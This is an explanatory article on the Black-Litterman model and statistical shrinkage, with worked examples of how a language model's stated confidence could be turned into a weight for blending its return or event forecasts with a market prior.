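# Black-Litterman weighting of language-model forecasts: can stated confidence set the weight?

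## What does it mean to shrink an AI forecast toward a prior?

The Black-Litterman model is a method for combining forecasts. Fischer Black and Robert Litterman developed it at the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 1990 to help investors decide how much money to put into each of the world's bond markets. The method starts with the returns that market prices imply, then adds the investor's opinions, weighting each one according to how uncertain the investor is about it. Researchers now get those opinions from language models, and some also get the uncertainty from them.

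Suppose that market prices imply a return of 5% on a share over the coming year, and a language model, working from the company's accounts and the news, forecasts 11% with very high stated confidence. The 5% is the prior, the estimate an investor holds before the new forecast arrives. A prior can also be a base rate, such as the share of days on which it rains. The 11% is the view, a forecast that someone wants to blend with the prior, and the blended estimate is the posterior. The posterior is 5% if the investor ignores the model and 11% if they accept its forecast outright, but a sensible estimate usually lies somewhere between.

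Statisticians call this partial move shrinkage. Pulling noisy estimates toward a sensible starting point makes them more accurate on average, because the most extreme ones are usually extreme partly by luck. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, illustrated the gain with 18 baseball players. They used each player's batting average over his first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict his average for the rest of it. Pulling the early averages about four fifths of the way toward the group mean, instead of using them unchanged as predictions, reduced total squared error from 17.56 to 5.01, on a scale that gives every average about the same variance.

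Shrinkage improved the prediction for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, who had started at .400. Shrinkage lowered his estimate to .290, but he batted .346 over the rest of the season, so the new estimate was slightly further off than the raw average. Clemente had already shown in earlier years that he was an exceptional hitter, so the group mean was a poor starting point for him. Shrinkage lowers the total error over many estimates but can make a particular one worse, especially when the prior leaves out something important.

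All 18 players had batted equally often, so the same degree of shrinkage suited them all. When some estimates are noisier than others, they should be shrunk more. Efron and Morris also analyzed rates of toxoplasmosis, a parasitic disease, in 36 cities in El Salvador, with each rate expressed as a departure from the one expected given the ages of the people sampled. City 1 had the highest figure, 29% above expectation, but with a standard deviation of 30 points. City 2 was 21% above, with a standard deviation of only 4 points. Their method cut City 1 to 3.5% and City 2 only to 19%, which moved City 1 from first place to twelfth.

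The same reasoning applies to the 5% and the 11% once each has a variance, which is the average squared distance between an estimate and the truth. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, and is easier to picture because it is in the same units as the estimate.) Each number is weighted in proportion to one divided by its variance. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 2 points, so its variance is 4. If the model's forecasts have a standard deviation of 4 points, their variance is 16, so the prior gets four times the weight of the model's view and the combined estimate moves a fifth of the way from 5% to 11%, to 6.2%. If the model is as accurate as the market, the estimate moves halfway, to 8%. If the model's standard deviation is 1 point, the estimate moves to 9.8%.

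"Very sure" therefore has no effect on the estimate until somebody turns it into a variance, and a modest difference in that variance changes the estimate a lot. The rule gives the smallest average squared error when the errors of the prior and the view are unrelated, neither is systematically too high or too low, and both variances are right. A language model that draws on the same news as the traders may well repeat the market's mistakes, which would violate the first condition. Chen and Lim (2020), in *A Generalized Black–Litterman Model*, point out that the classical model assumes both an unbiased expert and a correct statement of the expert's accuracy, and that such assumptions generally fail.

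### Why Black and Litterman built the model

According to Goldman Sachs's own history, Black and Litterman were asked in 1989 to help clients spread their bond holdings across countries. The standard tool at the time was Harry Markowitz's 1952 method for computing the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given amount of risk. An investor supplies the expected return and variance of every asset, along with the correlations between assets, and an optimiser calculates how much of each to hold.

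In practice the holdings made little sense. *Global Asset Allocation With Equities, Bonds, and Currencies* (Black and Litterman, 1991) gives the example of an investor who is slightly pessimistic about the American economy. The investor expects US bond yields to fall by a hundredth of a percentage point over three months instead of rising by as much, and US shares to gain 2.7% instead of 3.3%. This change moved the optimiser's holding of US bonds from 16.3% of the portfolio to 112.9%, and its holding of US shares from 29.7% to −30.6%, where a negative holding is a bet that the price will fall. The optimiser also bet heavily against Canadian bonds, although the investor had expressed no opinion about them. *The Intuition Behind Black-Litterman Model Portfolios* (He and Litterman, 1999) reports the same instability with a different starting point. It gives seven stock markets an equal expected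 return of 7%, then raises Germany's by 2.5 points and lowers France's and the United Kingdom's by 2.5, which produces a weight of −94.8% on France.

One problem is that investors have opinions about a few assets, while the optimiser needs an expected return for every one. Investors fill the gaps with historical averages or guesses, and the calculation, in Black and Litterman's words, "has no way to distinguish strongly held views from auxiliary assumptions." Black and Litterman instead filled the gaps with a prior, the returns at which supply would meet demand if all investors held identical views. An investor with no opinions then gets the market portfolio, and any opinions shift the holdings away from it, by more when they are firmer.

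This required them to distinguish the size of a view from how certain the investor is of it. In a footnote, they call the first "strength" and the second "confidence." The forecast of 11% is a strong view because it lies six points from the market, but we can't infer from that distance how much confidence it deserves. They describe confidence either as a standard deviation around the view or as a number of observations behind it, and the arithmetic is the same. For example, a batting average based on 450 attempts deserves more weight than one based on 45, whatever the two averages are.

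### Two meanings of confidence

With forecasts of events, the word becomes more slippery still. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain has stated an event probability. People often call this number the forecaster's confidence, and there is a standard way to grade it. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not, averaged over all forecasts. Lower is better. For the forecast of 70%:

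- if it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09;
- if it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced the measure in a form that adds the errors for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every score. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, worked through ten real forecasts that scored 0.19 on his scale, or 0.095 on the modern one. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% each time would have scored 0.42, or 0.21 on the modern scale. Brier advised forecasters with no skill to state the long-run frequency of rain every time. In shrinkage terms, they should give their own view no weight.

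An event probability does not reveal how sure the forecaster is of that probability. Someone can be almost certain, for example, that a fair coin has a 50% chance of heads. Suppose two people both forecast a 70% chance of rain, one after studying a thousand days with the same weather pattern and the other after glancing out of the window. The base rate is 30%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and for simplicity we blend the estimates in percentage points. If the careful forecaster's probabilities have a standard deviation of 5 points, the blended estimate is 62%. If the casual forecaster's have a standard deviation of 20 points, it is 38%. The two forecasts get different weights only because their standard deviations differ, yet both people receive the same Brier score for that day.

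In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney and Wails examine the same confusion in the probabilities that a language model assigns to the possible next pieces of its output. Researchers often treat a high probability as a sign that the model is certain of its answer. But when the prompt concerns a random event such as the throw of a die, the probabilities should match the odds, so a model that puts nearly all its probability on one face has the chances wrong, even though it is certain.

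*GlassBallAI*, a stock-forecasting project by the pseudonymous developer louidev (2026), ran into a related problem. It collected daily price forecasts from Google's Gemini models, each with a "confidence" between 0 and 1, and reported that forecasts with confidence between 0.8 and 0.9 got the direction right only about 28% of the time. A reader of the prompts pointed out that they had asked about the density of the evidence, which is neither the chance of being right nor the likely size of the error. The developer agreed and added a separate field for the probability of a correct direction. Anyone who used the original field to set weights would have been weighting forecasts by the amount of evidence and hoping that this tracked accuracy.

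### Wrong level and wrong ranking

Even when a forecaster's stated confidence addresses the right question about uncertainty, it can be wrong in two ways. The level may be wrong, so that every interval is too narrow by the same factor, or the ranking may be wrong, so that the forecasts stated with most confidence are no better than the rest. The figures below are for two invented models, one with each problem, and are standard deviations in percentage points. Half of each model's return forecasts have high stated confidence and half have low.

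| | Stated, surer half | Actual, surer half | Stated, less sure half | Actual, less sure half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong level | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Wrong ranking | 1 | 3.6 | 5 | 3.6 |

The model with the wrong level is badly overconfident. If its errors follow a normal distribution, its 90% intervals contain the truth only about 42% of the time. This is easy to fix by multiplying each stated standard deviation by three. The forecasts with smaller stated standard deviations are in fact more accurate, so after the correction they rightly get larger weights. Adjusting forecasts by a rule fitted to past outcomes is called recalibration.

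No multiplier helps the model with the wrong ranking. Its average stated variance is 13, which matches its actual variance, so a check of the overall level would miss the problem. A multiplier that corrected the more confident half of the forecasts would make the stated variances of the other half far too large. The best option is to ignore the stated confidence and assign every forecast a variance of 13.

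Sanders (1963) drew this distinction in meteorology, dividing probability forecasting into sorting, which puts occasions in order of likelihood, and labelling, which attaches a number to each group. Sanders also showed that the Brier score is the sum of a measure of each. Brier's paper has an example of good sorting with bad labels. In a series of 85 rain forecasts, it rained on 7% of the occasions where the forecaster had given a chance below 20%, and on only half of those where the forecaster had given 80% or more. Brier advised the forecaster to adjust the probability scale.

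Stated confidence can also match accuracy on average without separating correct forecasts from mistaken ones. Cash, Oppenheimer and Christie (2024), in *Quantifying Uncert-AI-nty*, asked people and chatbots to predict American football games and say how confident they were. ChatGPT's average confidence closely matched its share of correct picks, but it barely helped tell the correct picks from the mistaken ones. The same was true of every other group, including the people, with rank correlations from 0.05 to 0.24 across all groups. That chatbot is now several generations old, and football games are hard to predict. The GlassBallAI forecasts are more recent. The same reader who questioned their confidence field also rechecked them against public closing prices and did not reproduce the 28% figure. High-confidence forecasts had the direction right 55.5% of the time, against 56.6% for all forecasts,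 so the ranking was flat rather than inverted.

Confidence estimates that do well on both level and ranking may still change when someone rewords the prompt. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports such changes for methods that do well on level or on ranking.

### Where the weight comes from

Chen and Lim note that in the classical model, practitioners generally choose a view's uncertainty at their own discretion. Language models offer a shortcut because one can ask them repeatedly for both a forecast and its uncertainty. *LLM-Enhanced Black-Litterman Portfolio Optimization* (2025) turns the models' return forecasts into views and their predictive uncertainty into the confidence levels of those views.

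Others leave the stated confidence out of the calculation. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes a system in which a language model records an event probability and, in a separate field, a confidence level. The formula for combining five runs on the same question uses only the probabilities. It can also shrink their average toward 50%, by an amount fitted to the outcomes of other questions. This shrinkage helped on a tournament set of 113 questions, but on a larger set from the benchmark ForecastBench, the fitted amount was zero.

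Fitting a weight this way requires resolved questions and gives every forecast in the batch the same weight. Stated confidence is available from the first forecast and can vary between forecasts, so it could give each one its own weight. The question is whether a language model's stated confidence tracks its errors closely enough to do this, either as stated or after correction against past results.

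## How does the Black-Litterman formula weigh a view against a prior?

In the share example, each number's weight was proportional to one divided by its variance. The Black-Litterman formula applies the same rule to any number of assets at once. The user supplies a prior return for every asset, a list of views, and the uncertainty of both. The formula then produces a new estimate of every asset's return, with its own uncertainty. As in Black and Litterman's work, "return" means the return above what the investor could earn without risk.

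### The prior

Markowitz's method starts from expected returns and calculates holdings. Black and Litterman run it backwards. They take the holdings of the market as a whole and solve for the expected returns that would make those holdings the best choice. In the notation of He and Litterman, the answer is

π = δΣw

Here w lists each asset's share of total market value. Σ (sigma) is the covariance matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of returns moves together, with each asset's variance on the diagonal. δ (delta) measures how much extra return investors require for bearing risk, and He and Litterman set it to 2.5. Multiplying Σ by w gives each asset's covariance with the market, so an asset has a high prior return if it moves strongly with the market, not just if it is volatile.

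In He and Litterman's figures for seven stock markets, Japanese shares were more volatile than American ones, with a standard deviation of 21.0% a year against 18.7%. Yet the formula gives Japan a prior return of only 4.3%, against 7.6% for the United States. American shares made up 61.5% of the combined market and their correlation with Japanese shares was only 0.31, so Japanese shares spread an investor's risk and investors will accept a lower return on them.

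These prior returns are estimates too. Black and Litterman treat the true expected returns as unknown and distributed around π with covariance τΣ. They expect the scalar τ (tau) to be close to zero, because an asset's average return is much less uncertain than its return in any one period. Suppose the share in the example has yearly returns with a standard deviation of 20 points, and so a variance of 400. If τ is 0.01, the prior variance is 4 and its standard deviation is 2 points, as before.

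### The views

Each view has a row in a matrix called P, which has one column per asset. The return that each view predicts goes into a separate list, q. With three assets A, B and C, the view that A will return 11% becomes the row (1, 0, 0), with 11% in q. The view that A will beat B by 2 percentage points becomes the row (1, −1, 0), with 2% in q.

He and Litterman's example is a view that German shares will beat those of France and the United Kingdom by 5% a year. Its row has 1 for Germany, about −0.3 for France and −0.7 for the United Kingdom, in proportion to the size of those two markets, and zeros elsewhere. The prior returns already put Germany about 1.7 points ahead, so the view differs from the prior by only 3.3 points. The formula responds to this difference, q − Pπ, so a view that matches the prior leaves every estimate unchanged.

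The last input is Ω (omega), a matrix whose diagonal holds the variance of each view's error. Kolm and Ritter (2016), in *On the Bayesian interpretation of Black–Litterman*, compare a view to an observation of the future through a murky crystal ball. The view is then a noisy measurement of the true expected return, and Ω gives the variance of the noise.

### Deriving the weighted average

Take the single share again, with a prior of 5% and a standard deviation of 2 points, and a view of 11% with a standard deviation of 1 point. Call the true expected return μ. If both errors follow a normal distribution, a candidate value for μ becomes less plausible the further it lies from either number, and distance from the more precise number counts for more. Bayes' rule multiplies the two bell curves together. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the most plausible μ is the one that makes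 this sum smallest:

(μ − 5)²/4 + (μ − 11)²/1

Setting the derivative to zero gives (μ − 5)/4 + (μ − 11) = 0, so μ = (5/4 + 11)/(1/4 + 1) = 9.8.

Precision is one divided by the variance. The prior's precision is 0.25 and the view's is 1, and the posterior's precision is their sum, 1.25. The posterior variance is therefore 0.8 and the standard deviation about 0.89 points, smaller than the prior's or the view's. The weight on the view is its share of the total precision, 1/1.25 = 0.8. This also equals the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances, 4/(4 + 1).

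Kolm and Ritter derive the general formula in the same way, by collecting the terms in μ into one squared expression. With M for the posterior covariance and m for the posterior mean, it reads

M = [(τΣ)⁻¹ + PᵀΩ⁻¹P]⁻¹

m = M[(τΣ)⁻¹π + PᵀΩ⁻¹q]

The exponent −1 marks a matrix inverse, and multiplying by it is the matrix equivalent of dividing by a variance. Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped, and it maps the information in the views back to the individual assets. With one asset and one view, the two lines reduce to the arithmetic above.

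This table shows how the answer changes when only the view's uncertainty does:

| Standard deviation of the view (points) | Weight on the view | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 10.6% | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 9.8% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 8.0% | 1.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 6.2% | 1.79 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 5.4% | 1.94 |
| Infinite | 0 | 5% | 2 |

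As omega goes to zero, the posterior becomes the view, and as omega goes to infinity, it returns to the prior. The limit at zero is awkward in the formula above, because it means dividing by zero. A second version avoids this, and Meucci (2010), in *The Black-Litterman Approach*, recommends it as more stable to compute:

m = π + τΣPᵀ(PτΣPᵀ + Ω)⁻¹(q − Pπ)

The formula adds a correction to the prior. The correction is the difference between the views and the prior, multiplied by a weight. That weight is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the views' variance.

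### The root in Theil's mixed estimation

Black and Litterman note that an older technique, econometrician Henri Theil's mixed estimation, leads to the same formula. Theil and Arthur Goldberger introduced it in 1961 to let researchers add outside knowledge to a regression. Baum (2011), in *An interpretation and implementation of the Theil–Goldberger 'mixed' estimator*, contrasts it with constrained regression, where a researcher must either treat the outside knowledge as certain or discard it. Mixed estimation treats that knowledge as extra rows of data, each with its own error variance, and fits all the rows by weighted least squares. The share example has two rows, a reading of 5 with an error variance of 4 and a reading of 11 with an error variance of 1.

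Theil also proposed a test of whether the two sources are compatible, which has no counterpart in the Black-Litterman formula. With one asset, the test divides the squared gap between prior and view by the sum of their variances, which here gives 36/5 = 7.2. If both variances were right and neither source were biased, a value at least that large would occur only about 0.7% of the time. An investor who saw this result should suspect that at least one source is biased or less precise than stated.

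The problem cannot be detected from the posterior alone. The posterior standard deviation is 0.89 points whether the view is 11% or 5.5%, because the formula for M includes the uncertainties but not the forecasts. Baum reports that Swamy and Mehta criticised mixed estimation along these lines in 1983. They argued that it wrongly treats subjective predictions as random variables and that its standard errors give "a spurious sense of precision."

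### How one view changes other estimates

The example now includes a second share, B, which also has a prior of 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points. The errors in the two priors have a correlation of 0.5, so their covariance is 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 2. The view is still 11% with a standard deviation of 1 point, and it concerns only A.

- A moves by 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 of the six-point gap, to 9.8%.
- B moves by 2/(4 + 1) = 0.4 of the same gap, to 7.4%.

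B's estimate rose by 2.4 points even though nobody expressed a view about B. The prior's errors for A and B tend to go together, so if the prior was too low for A, it was probably too low for B as well. B's standard deviation also fell, but only from 2 to 1.79 points. With a correlation of zero, B's estimate would have stayed at 5%, and with a correlation of −0.5, it would have dropped to 2.6%.

A view on some assets also changes the expected returns of other assets whose prior errors are correlated with theirs, as is usually the case among shares. In Black and Litterman's seven-country example, the investor is certain that the return gap between American shares and American bonds will be 2 points instead of 5.5, and the expected return on Canadian shares falls from 7.28% to 4.58% as a result. Florencio (2026), who proposes neural networks as a source of views in *Grounding Investor Views*,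 writes that assets without a view keep their equilibrium returns, but that holds only when their prior errors are uncorrelated with those of the assets the views concern.

A view about two assets also changes the estimate for a third, by an amount that depends on how much of the assets' variation comes from a common factor. Black and Litterman describe three assets, A, B and C, each with a prior return of 1%, and a view, held with certainty, that A will beat B by 2 percentage points. If a common factor drives nearly all the returns and affects A most, A will most likely beat B because that factor rises, which would also lift C, so C's estimate increases to 2.9%. If most of the variation is specific to each asset, A beating B is weaker evidence that the factor has risen, and C's estimate increases only to 1.3%.

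He and Litterman prove that, without constraints, the best portfolio is the market portfolio plus some amount of each portfolio that appears in a view. An investor with a view on A alone therefore buys more A, and the estimate for B rises just enough to leave the holding of B unchanged. Had the investor raised A to 9.8% and left B at 5%, the optimiser would have cut the holding of B below its market weight, because B would have been a poor substitute for A. The older method produced erratic portfolios in this way.

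The correlation of 0.5 is questionable, though. Writing the prior uncertainty as τΣ assumes that errors in the prior correlate exactly as returns do, and nobody can observe those errors to check. Fuhrer and Hock (2024), in *Uncertainty in the Black-Litterman Model*, loosen the assumption by letting the investor choose a separate uncertainty for each asset's prior, but they keep the correlations of the returns. If the error in B's prior is unrelated to the errors in other assets' priors, the move to 7.4% has no basis.

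### What the formula assumes

The simple rule requires unbiased forecasts, correct variances, and view errors that are unrelated to the prior's errors. The full formula also assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the errors of different views are independent.

A biased view biases the posterior in proportion to the view's weight. If a model's forecasts are 2 points too high on average and get a weight of 0.8, the posterior is 1.6 points too high on average. A smaller omega increases the weight and therefore the error. Chen and Lim's generalised model corrects for this bias, but it needs a history of views and returns to estimate it.

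Returns are not normally distributed. *Black-Litterman and Beyond* (Kolm, Ritter and Simonian, 2021) cites a simulation of about a million years of trading that used a common volatility model with normal errors. The simulation never produced a fall close to the Dow Jones index's three largest of the twentieth century. If the errors of views were normal, a forecast of 11% and a forecast of 60% from the same source would get the same weight, say 0.8. If those errors also have fat tails, the weight should not be constant. The 11% forecast might still deserve 0.8, while the 60% forecast deserves almost no weight because a blunder is the more likely explanation for it.

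The hardest condition for a language model to meet is that its errors be independent of the market's. Suppose the model's errors have a standard deviation of 4 points, the market's have one of 2, and the correlation between them is 0.5. The standard formula gives the view a weight of 0.2. The weight that minimises the squared error is zero, because at that correlation the view adds nothing useful to the prior. An investor who uses 0.2 gets a forecast whose error has a standard deviation of 2.12 points, slightly worse than the 2 points from ignoring the model, while the formula gives 1.79.

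The same problem arises among the views. An investor could ask a model for its forecast four times, receive 11% each time with a standard deviation of 1 point, and enter the answers as four views. The formula would treat them as independent, raise their combined weight from 0.80 to 0.94 and give a posterior standard deviation of 0.49 points. But the four answers share most of their errors because they come from one model. Spears, Zohren and Roberts (2023) address this in *View fusion vis-à-vis a Bayesian interpretation of Black-Litterman for portfolio allocation* by merging overlapping views into one, with methods that allow for correlated errors, before applying the formula.

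As for omega, the formula accepts any positive number, and what a wrong one does to the result is a subject in itself.

### Expected and realised returns

Omega measures uncertainty about the expected return, not the far larger uncertainty about the year's actual return. In the share example, the 90% interval for the expected return runs from 8.3% to 11.3%. The actual return also varies around that average with a standard deviation of 20 points, so its 90% interval runs from about −23% to 43%.

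This matters when a user asks a forecaster for an interval. Suppose the error in a language model's estimate of the expected return has a standard deviation of 1 point. The correct 90% interval for next year's return is about −22% to 44%, which corresponds to a variance of 401. If the user enters 401 as omega, the weight on the view is 4/(4 + 401), or about 0.01, and the posterior is 5.1% instead of 9.8%. The view then has almost no effect on the posterior, even though the model's estimate was accurate and it gave the correct interval.

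Subtracting the variance of the returns should recover omega, since 401 − 400 = 1, but the result is too sensitive to small errors to be useful in practice. If the user put the standard deviation of returns at 20.1 points instead of 20, omega would come out at about −3, and a variance can't be negative. Spears and colleagues note that machine-learning forecasts often come with estimates of uncertainty, which researchers divide into aleatoric uncertainty, the randomness of the process itself, and epistemic uncertainty, which includes doubt about the model and its estimates. Only the doubt about the estimated mean belongs in omega.

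Some versions of the model do define omega by the actual return. Chen and Lim's summary of the classical model drops tau and treats a view as a noisy forecast of the return that will occur, and Meucci offers a similar reformulation. The prior variance in the share example is then 400 instead of 4. An omega of 1 means the forecaster can predict the year's actual return to within about a point, and the weight on the view becomes 400/401. The same two forecasts and the same omega then combine to give almost exactly 11% instead of 9.8%.

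Black and Litterman's three-asset example shows how much the result depends on the scale, tau. They assign a variance of 1 to the view that A will beat B by 2 points, and report an estimated gap of 1.6 points. The formula gives that figure only if tau is about 1, although the same paper expects tau to be close to zero. With tau at 0.05, the gap would be about 0.35 points.

### The same rule for event probabilities

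For the probability of an event, the simplest version of the rule weights the prior and the view by the number of observations each is worth. Suppose the prior is a 30% chance of rain and is worth 20 observations, as if it had rained on 6 of 20 similar days. The view is 70% and is worth 10 observations, as if it had rained on 7 of 10. Together that makes 13 rainy days out of 30, so the blended probability is 43.3%. The estimate has moved 10/30 of the way from the prior to the view, so the number of observations sets the weight, as precision did for returns.

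These observations may be imaginary, and Meucci calls them pseudo-observations in *Risk and Asset Allocation*. Their number, n, can be converted into a standard deviation for a probability p. If the uncertainty about p follows a beta distribution, the usual choice for an unknown proportion, its variance is p(1 − p)/(n + 1). For the 30% prior, the standard deviation is exactly 10 percentage points.

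The alternative is to blend log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so 30% becomes −0.85, 50% becomes 0 and 70% becomes 0.85. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so the assumption of normal errors is more reasonable for them than for percentages, which are confined to the range from 0 to 100. Giving the view a third of the weight, as before, yields −0.28, which converts back to 43%.

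The two methods agree here because both probabilities are moderate. With a prior of 2%, a view of 30% and the same weights, averaging the probabilities gives 11.3%, while averaging the log-odds gives 5.3%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) calls these methods linear and logarithmic pooling, respectively. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) derives a weighted form of logarithmic pooling from a prior for the event and from each expert's bias, accuracy and dependence on the others. This form closely resembles the Black-Litterman formula. Theory does not settle which method to choose for every use. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes an AI forecasting system that averages its repeated runs in log-odds on one benchmark because this worked better there. However, the paper reports no consistent advantage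 over averaging the probabilities.

In both methods the weight should come from evidence of accuracy, but some rules base it on the forecast probability itself. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), which combines pairs of language-model forecasts, includes as a baseline a "precision" rule that gives more weight to forecasts closer to 0 or 1. Such a rule would give a careless forecast of 99% more weight than a carefully researched forecast of 50%.

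Averaging also assumes that the prior and the view are two noisy measurements of the same probability. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) criticises this assumption, because an average always stays within the range of the forecasts and is too close to 50% even when each forecast is well calibrated. If forecasters hold separate pieces of evidence, the combined forecast should reflect all of them. *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which two experts share a prior of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Each finds evidence that doubles the odds to 8 to 1, or 89%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the odds should double twice, to 16 to 1, or 94%. Averaging leaves the forecast at 89%. Multiplying the experts' odds gives 64 to 1, or 98.5%, because it counts the shared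 prior twice.

A language model's forecast raises the same difficulty when it already reflects the base rate. If the model started from a 30% chance of rain and raised it to 70% after finding evidence, the 70% is a posterior. Blending it with the base rate would count the 30% twice. Moving the forecast back toward 30% would need a separate justification, such as a record of the model overreacting to evidence.

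## How is the uncertainty of a human view set?

The formula needs a variance for every view, but people who forecast returns rarely have one. Economists can explain why a share should return 11%, and may add that they are fairly sure of it, but few could say whether the variance of their error is 1 or 16. Investors have adopted several conventions for setting the variance, which give very different results for the share from the earlier examples. Its prior is 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the view is 11%, and its yearly returns have a standard deviation of 20 points, which makes tau 0.01.

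### Volatility as a stand-in

He and Litterman set omega to tau times the variance of returns on the portfolio in the view. Here that portfolio is the share itself, with a variance of 400, so omega is 0.01 × 400 = 4. The prior variance is also 4, so the view gets a weight of 0.5 and the posterior is 8%.

This rule gives any single view a weight of one half, because it sets omega equal to the prior variance of whatever the view concerns. In the example of German shares, the estimated lead over France and the United Kingdom rises from about 1.7 points to about 3.4, halfway to the 5 points in the view. It would rise by the same amount whether the view came from a guess or a year's research. Users can depart from this default in He and Litterman's method, which defines confidence as one divided by omega. An investor who is half as confident doubles omega, which lowers the weight to a third.

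The rule assumes that volatile assets are harder to forecast. Kolm and colleagues call it convenient but "not theoretically justified," because confidence in a forecast is different from the volatility of a return. An economist may know least about the least volatile market. One possible defense of the rule is that unforeseeable events limit the accuracy of any forecast. Kolm and colleagues answer that this would only keep omega from being too small. The defense is also weakened because unforeseeable events limit forecasts of the actual return, while omega in this version of the model measures the error in the expected return.

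The weight also depends heavily on the constant of proportionality. He and Litterman's constant is tau. Meucci instead divides the variance of the view's portfolio by an overall confidence number. If that number is 1, omega is 400 and the weight is about 0.01. Two investors could both report making omega proportional to variance, yet one could give the view fifty times the weight that the other did.

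According to Kolm and colleagues, Black and Litterman acknowledged that nobody knows the uncertainties precisely, and discussed raising them until the resulting portfolio looked balanced enough. An omega chosen this way depends on which portfolios the investor prefers and does not measure the forecaster's accuracy.

### Does tau matter?

Because He and Litterman's omega contains tau, the value of tau has no effect on the posterior mean. To see why, write Ω as τD, where D does not depend on tau. The two lines of the formula become

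M = τ[Σ⁻¹ + PᵀD⁻¹P]⁻¹

m = τ[Σ⁻¹ + PᵀD⁻¹P]⁻¹ × (1/τ)[Σ⁻¹π + PᵀD⁻¹q]

In the second line, τ and 1/τ cancel. Devanathan, Tzikas and Boyd checked this by simulating a portfolio in *Simple Dynamic Stock/Bond/Gold Portfolios* (2026), and τ values of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.5 gave the same results to six significant figures.

Tau still affects M, the posterior covariance. In the share example, the posterior mean is 8% whether tau is 0.01 or 0.04, but the posterior standard deviation rises from 1.41 points to 2.83. Tau also affects the view's weight when the investor has an actual estimate of the view's error variance. With omega fixed at 1, the weight is 0.80 when tau is 0.01 and 0.95 when tau is 0.05. An investor who measures omega therefore needs a sensible tau as well.

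There is little agreement on how to set tau. Allaj (2013), in *The Black–Litterman model*, calls it the model's "most mysterious" parameter and proposes estimating it with regressions. The software company MathWorks mentions two choices in a worked example, 0.025 and 1/n, where n is the number of observations. The 1/n choice rests on an analogy, because the prior comes from market prices and not from an average of past returns. If the 5% were an average of n yearly returns, its variance would be 400/n, so tau would be 1/n. Thirty years of data would then make tau 0.033 and the standard deviation of the prior 3.7 points. Reducing that to the 2 points in the example would take 100 years of data.

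Fuhrer and Hock say investors have no guidelines for setting or interpreting tau. In their version, an investor can set the uncertainty of each asset's prior by stating a confidence interval. Someone who gave a 90% interval of 1.7% to 8.3% for the share's expected return would get the standard deviation of 2 points. An interval is easier to understand than tau, but the method relies on people being able to state intervals of the right width.

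### Confidence as a percentage

Thomas Idzorek offered investors a more familiar scale in *A Step-by-Step Guide to the Black-Litterman Model* (2007). The investor rates each view from 0% to 100%. At 100%, omega is zero and the portfolio shifts as far as the view can push it. At 0%, the portfolio stays where it was. A rating of 80% produces 80% of the full shift, and the method works backwards to the omega that achieves this. For a single view with confidence C, the answer is

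ω = prior variance × (1 − C)/C

When C is 80%, omega is 4 × 0.2/0.8 = 1, the weight on the view is 0.8 and the posterior is 9.8%. He and Litterman's rule is equivalent to setting C at 50%.

The percentage on Idzorek's scale is the fraction of the distance the estimate moves from the market's return to the investor's forecast, though it can be mistaken for the probability that the view is right. Suppose an investor's own analysis gives an 80% chance that a stock's expected return is above the market's 5%. If the error is normal, a forecast of 11% then has a standard deviation of about 7.1 points. Omega, the variance of that error, is 51, so the weight on the view is 0.07 and the posterior is 5.4%. If the investor enters this 80% on Idzorek's scale, the view gets a weight of 0.80, about eleven times what it should have.

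The rating compares the investor's accuracy with the market's. A confidence of 80% makes omega a quarter of the prior variance, so the investor is claiming an error variance a quarter of the market's. Even at 50%, which sounds modest, the investor is claiming to be as accurate as the market. I doubt that many people who choose a round number on this scale are thinking of that comparison.

### Past forecast errors

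A record of earlier forecasts seems the obvious source for omega, but the forecasts can be compared only with actual returns, because nobody observes the expected return. Suppose a forecaster's 20 yearly forecasts for the share have a mean squared error of 416 against actual returns. Subtracting the variance of returns, 400, leaves an omega of 16, which gives a weight of 0.2 and a posterior of 6.2%.

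However, twenty forecasts are far too few for this. If the errors are normal and independent, the 416 has a standard error of about 130, so the record is too short to distinguish an omega of 16 from one of 1 or 100. Reducing the standard error to 16 would take about 1,350 forecasts. An analyst who covers many shares accumulates forecasts faster, but shares rise and fall together, so 50 forecasts for the same year contain much less information than 50 independent ones. Using a single variance for the whole record also gives every forecast the same weight, even those the forecaster doubted.

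Kolm and colleagues describe a different use of the manager's record, in Meucci's copula-opinion pooling. This method mixes the whole probability distribution of the view with that of the prior, in proportions c and 1 − c. The investor can choose c by conviction or base it on the manager's past forecasting success, which they call a "batting average." If that means the share of forecasts that got the direction right, a manager with a 60% record would move the expected return to 8.6%. But a manager who tossed a coin would be right half the time and would still move it to 8%, although a sensible conversion from record to c would give the coin tosses no weight.

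The table collects the weights that these rules assign to the same forecast of 11%:

| Rule | What the investor supplies | Omega | Weight on the view | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional to variance, constant of tau | Nothing further | 4 | 0.50 | 8.0% |
| Proportional to variance, constant of 1 | Nothing further | 400 | 0.01 | 5.1% |
| Idzorek's scale | Confidence of 80% | 1 | 0.80 | 9.8% |
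| Past errors | Error variance of 16 | 16 | 0.20 | 6.2% |
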